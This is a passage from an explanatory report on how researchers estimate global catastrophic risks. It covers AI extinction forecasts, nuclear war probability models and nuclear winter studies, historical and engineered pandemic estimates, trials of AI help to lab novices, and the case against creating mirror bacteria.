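| Method | Literature review with common questions | Modelled gap between best and worst futures | Overview and expert article for each risk |
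| Main result | Risk rising overall, mainly from human activity | Obesity has the largest total, while nuclear war and malicious AI could cause extinction | Five risks need stronger governance |
| Notable omissions | Long-running diseases | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, mirror life, loss of control over AI | Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes, AI outside military decisions |

### How assumptions change the order

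Even with a fixed list and a common unit, a risk's rank can change a lot when the assessor changes one assumption. AI is an example, using a rough calculation that is not the commission's. If extinction killed 10 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss would be 400 billion life-years. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 1.6 billion life-years, and the specialists' 3% chance gives 12 billion. If these figures replaced the commission's total for AI, the superforecasters' estimate would put AI last of the six threats in the earlier table, just below climate change, and the specialists' would put it fourth, above nuclear war.

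The assumption of 40 years per death may be too low. Europa Press reports that action against nuclear war could prevent about 133 million deaths and the 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. Most people have fewer than 70 years left to live, so the total probably includes illness and injury among survivors or assumes a generous life expectancy. Using 70 years for AI as well changes the order again.

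| Chance of extinction | Years lost per person | Expected loss | Place among the six threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 1.6 billion | Sixth |
| 0.4% | 70 | 2.8 billion | Fifth |
| 3% | 40 | 12 billion | Fourth |
| 3% | 70 | 21 billion | Second |
| 10% | 40 | 40 billion | First |

The view in the last row is not extreme among people who work on AI. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Any probability above about 5.8% would rank AI above obesity, even at 40 years per person.

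The commission's total for malicious AI, 10.4 billion DALYs, is much closer to the specialists' 12 billion than to the superforecasters' 1.6 billion. We can't tell from this which forecast the commission used, because its total may include disasters short of extinction. Amenable DALYs also depend on how far policy could reduce the risk. If the best policies lowered a 3% risk only to 1.5%, the amenable loss would be 6 billion DALYs, and AI would rank below nuclear war.

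The 2100 cut-off also affects the order of threats, not just their totals, because they don't all cause harm at a steady rate. Europa Press notes that without deep emissions cuts, damage from climate change will keep accumulating after 2100. The cut-off matters even more for extinction, because the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Suppose that, without extinction, 100 million people would be born in each of the 1,000 years after 2100, and that each would have 70 healthy years. Extinction would eliminate another 7 trillion life-years. A 0.4% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 28 billion life-years, which raises the superforecasters' total from 1.6 billion to 29.6 billion and puts AI first.

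But a fair comparison also has to project the harm from other threats over the same 1,000 years. Obesity causes about 0.3 billion amenable DALYs a year on the commission's figures. If that continued, its total would be about 330 billion, more than AI's under either group's forecast (the specialists' 3% gives 222 billion). If people solved obesity within about 20 years of 2100, AI would come first even on the superforecasters' figure. Obesity seems very unlikely to go untreated for a thousand years, whereas extinction is permanent. Counting future generations therefore probably favours extinction risks, but only because ordinary problems are likely to end.

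### Assessing all the risks together

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have proposed an integrated assessment. It would combine research on all the global catastrophic risks and compare actions by how well they would reduce those risks, so the ranking of hazards would matter less.

The difference appears when one action helps against several hazards. Suppose an emergency food programme costs $30 billion and would save 100 million people in any global famine. Over the programme's lifetime, the chance of such a famine is 1% from nuclear war, 0.5% from a volcanic eruption and 1.5% from crop disease.

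| Famine considered | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war only | 1 million | $30,000 |
| Volcano only | 500,000 | $60,000 |
| Crop disease only | 1.5 million | $20,000 |
| All three | 3 million | $10,000 |

If a funder will pay up to $15,000 per life, the programme would fail each of three separate assessments but pass an integrated one. An integrated assessment could also show when an action against one hazard makes another worse.

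Willis and colleagues recommend something similar when they advise governments to build a portfolio of measures and favour those that address several risks. But they don't calculate what each measure is worth. A full integrated assessment would need at least rough probabilities for hazards that they thought too uncertain to quantify. The assessors would also have to choose a unit, a final year and a group of forecasters, and they could make those choices visible by calculating the results several ways. A food programme that looks worthwhile on both the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures, whether or not future generations are counted, would be a safer choice than one that depends on a single set of assumptions.

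## Assessing nuclear war

Historians, political scientists and risk analysts study how a nuclear war might start, while fire scientists, climate modellers and crop scientists study its effects. Assessing the risk requires both kinds of research, but their results are hard to combine because one study may estimate the probability that a single bomb is used, while another estimates the deaths from a war using thousands of bombs.

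### Turning near misses into probabilities

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so analysts also study the occasions when another might have started. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents since 1945. One is the Second World War, and the other 59 include crises, accidents and false alarms.

To estimate the annual probability of war from such a list, an analyst multiplies the number of incidents per year by the chance that each one leads to war. Fifty-nine incidents in 72 years is about 0.8 a year. If each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the annual risk was about 0.8%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it was about 0.008%. The absence of war is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the chance of getting through all 59 incidents safely is 55% in the first case and 99% in the second. It is strong evidence against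 a 10% chance per incident, which would have left only a 0.2% chance of avoiding war.

Historians disagree about how dangerous the incidents were. Patricia Lewis and her colleagues argued in 2014 that many came quite close to nuclear war, and Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had. The evidence about a single incident can support either view. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, who never came close to firing.

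A false alarm that officers dismiss is also ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that the sensors can fail and that the checks can work. Baum and colleagues published no probabilities because they decided that estimating them from their list would take too much guesswork.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, had tried to limit the guesswork in 2008 by splitting one route to war into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban one, of which one did. For the remaining steps he had no data, so he assumed a 10–50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this leads to full-scale war. The annual risk is then between

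0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% and 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%

The whole factor of 25 comes from the two steps that have never happened. The first two numbers are also uncertain. Baum and colleagues point out that a slightly different history could have produced one starting event or five.

### Fault trees for nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a war that starts because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. They assumed that both countries handle alarms roughly as the United States does:

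1. A satellite or radar reports a possible missile, and operators check the report. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. If a second type of sensor agrees, officers assess the threat. In each of those years this happened either twice or not at all.
3. If the officers are confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. No American case is known. Russia had one in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile from a submarine.

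In a crisis, one alarm that operators can't explain in time may be enough to reach the president. If checks take *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is *e*^(−*w*/*y*) in the model. If checks take two minutes on average, for example, the chance is 0.7% when leaders have ten minutes and 13.5% when they have four. Submarines close to the coast leave leaders the least time. In the model, the median annual probability of war falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's shores.

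The model also includes crises, which last 13 to 30 days and most likely occur once every 50 years. On average the two countries would spend only about half a day a year in crisis, yet crises account for about half of the risk.

Because many inputs were uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7% a year. When they assumed that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3% and the middle 90% ranged from 0.001% to 5%. The top of the main range is hard to believe, because at 7% a year the chance of avoiding such a war from 1975 to 2012, the period the model covers, would have been only 7%.

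The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Because no leader has done this, the model applies Laplace's rule to the cases where leaders held back. With one such case, the rule gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch. That figure reflects the lack of data far more than anything known about presidents. If false alarms become rarer, the same method gives the next one a higher chance of reaching the president, because there is less evidence that officers dismiss them. The alarm counts are more than 40 years old, because the American warning command stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

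The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues covers every route to war that they could identify, 14 in all. In six of them a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first, during a conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis. In the other eight it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The annual rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two groups:

(serious threats per year × chance that one provokes a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that one provokes "retaliation")

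Even without numbers, the two terms show why some policies are hard to judge. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter attacks, which lowers the first term, but it gives officers less time to catch a mistake, which raises the second. Whether high alert makes war less likely depends on the sizes of the two terms, which nobody knows. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that quantitative methods of this kind can depend heavily on their assumptions.

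### The 2024 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters directly for probabilities in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

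| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| American public (401 people) | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter at 1% or lower and another quarter at 18.5% or higher. Those with high estimates cited wars and tensions involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates cited deterrence, and some doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless major cities were attacked.

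The organisers also asked how particular events would change the forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, and would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it did. For an expert who starts at 5%, the risk is 11.5% with an invasion, so it must be about 2.8% without one for the overall risk to be 5%. More than half of that expert's total risk is therefore in scenarios where China invades. Many other events, including a North Korean nuclear test and an accidental explosion, would not change the median participant's forecast. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accident, because it might frighten governments into acting.

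Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk, counting only the policy's own effects and not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how it could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% |
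| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% |
| Nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

A communications network ranked highest, but participants doubted that it would be set up. The median expert gave it a 15% chance, rising to 25% if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote it. The median expert also thought the network would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. At the minimum toll of 10 million deaths, the $500 million would save 0.1 × 0.0085 × 10 million = 8,500 expected lives, at about $59,000 each. On the superforecasters' figures, it would save about 800, at $625,000 each. Both costs are low by the standards of American regulators, so the disagreement about probability may not matter much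 here.

Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, which are among the regions where a war might begin. The organisers emailed 514 specialists, and the most worried may have been more willing to take part.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Estimates for nuclear war often refer to different events. The table converts several of them to annual probabilities, assuming the risk is the same each year. Williams and colleagues review the surveys from 1997 and 2005, among others.

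| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's model | Crisis leads to full-scale US–Russian war | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues' model | US or Russia launches after a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
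| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The highest figure covers the widest range of events, as expected, but differences in definition explain only part of the spread. The 2024 panel also estimated the chance that a state would launch by mistake before 2030, using a definition from Barrett and his colleagues. The median expert said 1.3% and the median superforecaster 0.1%. The 2013 model's median implies about 5% over the same period for the United States and Russia alone.

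Forecasters may also pay too little attention to the size of the event. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, the median forecast was 1% for a nuclear war by 2045 that would kill at least 10 million people, about an eightieth as many. The groups and dates differed, but the second estimate should have been higher because its death threshold was so much lower.

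Forecasters can disagree widely even on a precise question about the near future. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. They presumably multiplied several small probabilities for which no one has data, so modest differences at each step would have compounded.

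### From burning cities to a colder climate

The immediate deaths from a nuclear war would depend on how many weapons hit which targets. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the planet and ruin harvests, which is a much larger concern. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traces this idea to a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks on smoke from forest fires.

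In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan extended the calculation to cities. They took war scenarios ranging from 100 to 25,000 megatons of explosive power, with a mix of targets, and calculated how much smoke and dust would rise and how much sunlight it would block. Their main scenario, of 5,000 megatons, produced 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures on northern continents fell to about −23°C. This cooling became known as nuclear winter. A National Research Council study two years later found a milder but still severe cooling of 10–20°C.

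Arsenals have shrunk since then, so later studies have often considered smaller wars. In 2007 Toon and his colleagues estimated that 100 bombs of about the size dropped on Hiroshima would produce up to 5 million tonnes of soot, depending on the country attacked. When Alan Robock's group put that much soot into a climate model, the simulated world cooled by 1.25°C and got about 10% less rain and snow. The effects lasted roughly ten years.

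To estimate the soot, researchers multiply four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

The second is especially uncertain. Suppose that each of 100 bombs burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, that all the fuel burns and that 2% of it becomes soot. With 20 kilograms of fuel per square metre, which building surveys suggest is typical of an American city, the fires produce about 0.5 million tonnes of soot. Toon's group instead assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person, which is 220 kilograms per square metre in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. That raises the total to 5.7 million tonnes. A later study of Washington found anything from 3 to 38 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use.

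The height of the smoke matters as much as the amount. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can last for years. Sunlight also heats dark smoke, which makes it rise further. Smoke from Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in early 2020. Wartime city fires have varied a lot. The smoke over Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 9–12 kilometres, while the fire at Nagasaki covered only a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima.

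### The Los Alamos challenge

In 2018 Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war like the one in Toon's study. Using fuel data from an American suburb, they found that only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and that the climate hardly changed. But when they put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere, the simulated climate cooled by up to 2°C. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether that much soot would reach the stratosphere, but broadly agreed about what it would do there.

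Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had chosen a place with too little to burn and simulated too short a fire. The Los Alamos team stood by its result. The objection about fuel is strong, because a suburb is a poor guide to the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities. But it doesn't show that fires in those centres would produce 5 million tonnes of soot. Modern buildings may contain less wood than Hiroshima's did, and according to the National Academies, how rubble burns is still poorly understood.

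Work at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that either side could be right, depending on conditions. Benjamin Wagman and his colleagues found in 2020 that plumes only 2–4 kilometres high had negligible effects on the climate, while more intense fires had larger effects. Smoke rose higher with more fuel and moister air, and stayed lower in strong winds.

### From a colder climate to famine

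The most widely cited death tolls come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could feed. Five of the amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

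| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Both assumptions raise the estimated death tolls, the first because some countries could export food. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive, while the rest starve. This lowers the estimates, because real governments would probably waste food or lose control of its distribution. It is unclear which errors are larger.

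The study takes the amount of soot as given, so its death tolls are only as reliable as the fire estimates behind them. For the 100-bomb war, the table lists 27 million deaths without a famine and 282 million with one, about ten times as many. The median probabilities given by the experts and superforecasters in the 2024 panel differed by a factor of five. For a war of that size, resolving the disagreement about soot could therefore change the expected death toll more than resolving the panel's disagreement about probability.

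### What the official reviews add

The National Academies' 2025 study reviewed each step from detonation to social collapse, but left out radioactive fallout and did no modelling of its own. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads. The largest has fewer than half the weapons in Xia's worst case, partly because the committee thought a country would probably keep about half its arsenal in reserve.

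The committee judged climate modelling "relatively robust". It found the greatest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond, but did not rank the two. The fires probably matter most for whether a regional war would cause a global famine. Once a large amount of soot is in the stratosphere, the number of deaths depends more on trade, rationing and whether governments keep functioning. The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the inputs. Months after the study appeared, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

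The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, and they are due to report in 2027. Their remit includes radiation, which the American committee did not assess.

None of these models shows nuclear war killing everyone. Xia's worst case would leave about a billion people alive. Extinction would require a further cause, such as a lasting collapse that prevented the survivors from growing food or having children. RAND's researchers listed extinction as a possible result of nuclear war, but had little confidence that anyone understands the step from mass death to extinction. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from nuclear war also rest on judgement about the survivors' chances, which the climate and crop models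 do not cover.

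## Assessing pandemics and engineered organisms

Researchers have far more past cases of epidemics than of nuclear war, so they can estimate the risk of natural pandemics from a long record. But no pandemic in that record killed most of humanity, and past outbreaks are a poor guide to pathogens that people might engineer. Researchers assess the risk from engineered pathogens using judgement, rough models and, recently, experiments on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

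### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics early. To compare outbreaks from different centuries, they calculated each one's intensity:

intensity = deaths / (duration × world population)

The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year on this measure. COVID-19 killed about 0.33 per thousand per year up to July 2021.

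About 62% of the epidemics fell below 0.001 per thousand per year. Marani and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the rest. The chance that a given epidemic reaches an intensity of at least *i* is

*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

By this estimate, about one epidemic in 285 (0.35%) reaches the intensity of the 1918 influenza. In the tail of the curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is still about a fifth as likely.

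An annual probability also depends on how many epidemics start each year, and that number varied ninefold over the period. Marani and colleagues therefore counted epidemics in 20-year blocks instead of assuming a constant rate. The expected interval between epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza was 181 years around 1918 and is 877 years based on the 2000–2019 count. The table gives their present-day results, with the chances per year and per century calculated from the intervals.

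| Event | Deaths per thousand per year | Average interval | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 129 years | 0.78% | 54% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 523 years | 0.19% | 17% |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 877 years | 0.11% | 11% |

The middle row is a guess at what COVID-19 would have done without lockdowns and contact tracing. All these chances could rise, because new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the rate of emergence tripled, an epidemic like that of 1918 would be expected about once every 292 years.

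Samotsvety's starting estimate of 4% a year for a large natural pandemic is about five times the figure for COVID-19 in the table. The forecasters counted HIV/AIDS, which Marani and colleagues excluded because it is still active, and used the past 100 years instead of the past 20. It isn't obvious which choice is better. A 20-year count reflects present conditions but contains few epidemics. The curve itself is based on data from a world with hardly any antibiotics and almost no air travel.

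The published numbers have also changed a great deal. In 2021 Marani and colleagues gave intervals of 59 years for COVID-19 and 400 years for the 1918 influenza. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled both. The corrected interval for the 1918 influenza, 877 years, is far outside the original 95% range of 332 to 489 years. That range allowed for errors in old death tolls but not for a mistake in the analysis, the kind of error Ord and colleagues warned about. The paper's summary box still gives a 38% lifetime chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, although the corrected text gives 17%.

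### Beyond the worst epidemic on record

The curve has no upper end, so it can be extrapolated, with caution, to pandemics much worse than 1918. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues put the average interval between pandemics that kill most of humanity at less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. With a threshold of 500 deaths per thousand people per year, the corrected figures give an interval of about 21,000 years, or a chance of roughly 0.5% per century.

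Such a pandemic would be almost 90 times as intense as the worst in the data, and the curve gives impossible results when extended that far. About 61% of the pandemics it places above 500 deaths per thousand people per year are also above 1,000, which would mean more deaths in a year than there are people. The 0.5% is therefore hard to take seriously as an estimate.

A smaller extrapolation is easier to defend. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in one or two years would have an intensity of 50 to 100, and the curve implies a 1–2% chance of such a pandemic between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of a natural pandemic of that size. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though some of the superforecasters may have started from similar research.

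There are biological reasons to expect fewer extreme pandemics than the curve implies. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that to threaten extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat medical countermeasures. There may also be an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. But the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after Europeans arrived with several new diseases, and disease wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. These cases show that near-total losses can happen in a population without immunity, although neither involved billions of people on every continent.

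### Three estimates for engineered pandemics

States used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000, or about once every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved that rate to a 10% annual chance because many of the cases happened during rare wars between great powers. None of the cases came close to a global catastrophe, so the researchers estimated the risk of extinction in three other ways.

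In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Nobody had checked how well calibrated the participants were.

For the second estimate, they started from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which gave a 0.002–0.1% annual chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally cause a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016–0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse.

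The third used power laws for deaths from terrorism and war. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is about *x*^(−0.5), so the chance of more than five billion deaths is about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale ends in extinction. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41. They assumed one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

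| Approach | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|
| Survey | 2% (by 2100) |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 0.005% |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different things. The conference participants could allow for any weapon invented this century, whereas the other estimates extrapolate from past attacks or current research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think most of the risk comes from future technology, and if they are right, the low estimates leave most of it out.

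The rest comes largely from numbers nobody can observe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100, the estimate for research would be 0.016–0.8% per century, with an upper end within a factor of three of the survey's figure. The formula for the terrorism estimate starts from attacks that kill at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents recorded between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold.

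Even so, the range may be narrow enough for some decisions. They assumed that better health systems would cost $250 billion over a century and reduce the extinction risk by 1%. If future generations count fully, saving a year of life this way costs between 12 cents and $1,600 across all three approaches, while preventing small attacks costs at least $250,000 per year of life. Reducing extinction risk is therefore better value whichever estimate is right. With a 5% discount rate, saving a year of life costs $1,300 to $52,000 on the survey's figures but $330,000 to $16 million on the research figures. Ordinary health care in rich countries is usually considered good value below $100,000 per year of life, so a government that discounts the future has to decide which estimate to believe.

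### How much AI adds

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of how language models and specialised biological design tools affect biological risk, and found the research at an early stage and often speculative. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

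| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar. The safeguards were closed model weights with protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and laws in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove nearly nine tenths of the added risk, but this estimate assumes that AI companies and governments adopt all of them.

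Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Simply raising the forecast to 1.5% would be a mistake, however, because an expert asked to imagine that result in early 2026 may have pictured a world where AI had also improved in many other ways.

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks,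 compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. The median predictions of the 77 forecasters they had asked were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about five and four people, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But a true success rate of 27% would have produced around 20 successes. When the forecasters learned the results, their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI raised success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they would put it at 0.7%.

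So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. The test measured knowledge, but these novices seem to have been held back more by a lack of practical skill. That may change, because the models in the trial are more than a year old, and NTI's *Risky Business*, a scan of trends in AI and biology, describes automated and remotely operated laboratories that reduce the need for years of hands-on training. A trial in which people do the lab work by hand would not detect the effect of such laboratories.

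None of these figures is the probability of a global catastrophe, which would kill thousands of times as many people. If the power law for terrorism also applied here, an event that killed 800 million people would be about 90 times as rare as one that killed 100,000. A 0.3% annual risk of the smaller event would then mean about 0.003% for the larger.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every such molecule at once. Some scientists had begun work towards making one, out of curiosity and for possible uses in medicine.

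In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against it in *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, included researchers who had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Most of the group had initially doubted that there was a serious danger. They changed their minds after working through an argument that no single discipline could have completed:

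1. Synthetic biologists judged that someone could probably make a mirror bacterium, though not for at least a decade and only with large investments.
2. Immunologists found that many immune defences recognise molecules by their handedness, so people, animals and plants might fail to fight off an infection.
3. Ecologists considered whether the bacterium could survive outdoors. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
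4. Biosecurity specialists concluded that accidents or deliberate changes could defeat any built-in safeguards, and that nobody could distribute countermeasures across whole ecosystems.

An immunologist working alone might have assumed that mirror bacteria would starve outside a laboratory, and an ecologist might not have known how much immunity depends on molecular shape. The group thinks the bacteria could find enough food in nature, because some common nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

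The evidence is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist digestion by immune cells and often fail to trigger antibodies, but nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one, which is what the group wants to prevent. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they can't rule out the worst case. The timing is also uncertain. According to *The story of mirror life* (2025), estimates run from 10 to 50 years, and the biologist Jack Szostak, one of the 38, thinks it is "probably quite some ways" off. A sceptic could fairly add that scientists who weren't persuaded would not have signed.

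Still, the warning deserves more weight than most. People usually exaggerate the importance of their own research, but some of these authors were arguing to end a project they had hoped to pursue. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, comes from John Glass, another of the authors, who builds synthetic cells.

The Lancet Commission thought it too early to quantify this risk, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the chance of someone making a mirror bacterium this century is 5–50%, the chance of it then escaping is 10–50%, and the chance of it then killing a quarter of humanity is 1–20%. The overall risk is anywhere from 0.005% to 5%, a factor of a thousand. But even the lowest figure means 100,000 expected deaths, and society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. The group found few benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways, and it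 wants research on individual mirror molecules to continue. A government can therefore act sensibly on mirror bacteria without a good estimate of the risk. This is much harder to do for a technology that people already depend on.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody fund or permit work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that authorities restrict a few essential components. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions follow-up meetings to scrutinise the findings, including one at the National University of Singapore. In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous experiments, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. No government had yet passed a law against such research, and scientists disagreed about whether one should. A funding rule doesn't stop privately funded laboratories,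 which the administration can't regulate without Congress.

Researchers are also working on detection, which the group had suggested in case prevention fails. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible method. Early detection might help contain a laboratory accident, but it would do much less once the bacteria had spread through soil and water.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

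An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. People who assess biological risk face this problem constantly, because a detailed explanation of why a pathogen would be dangerous could help someone make it.

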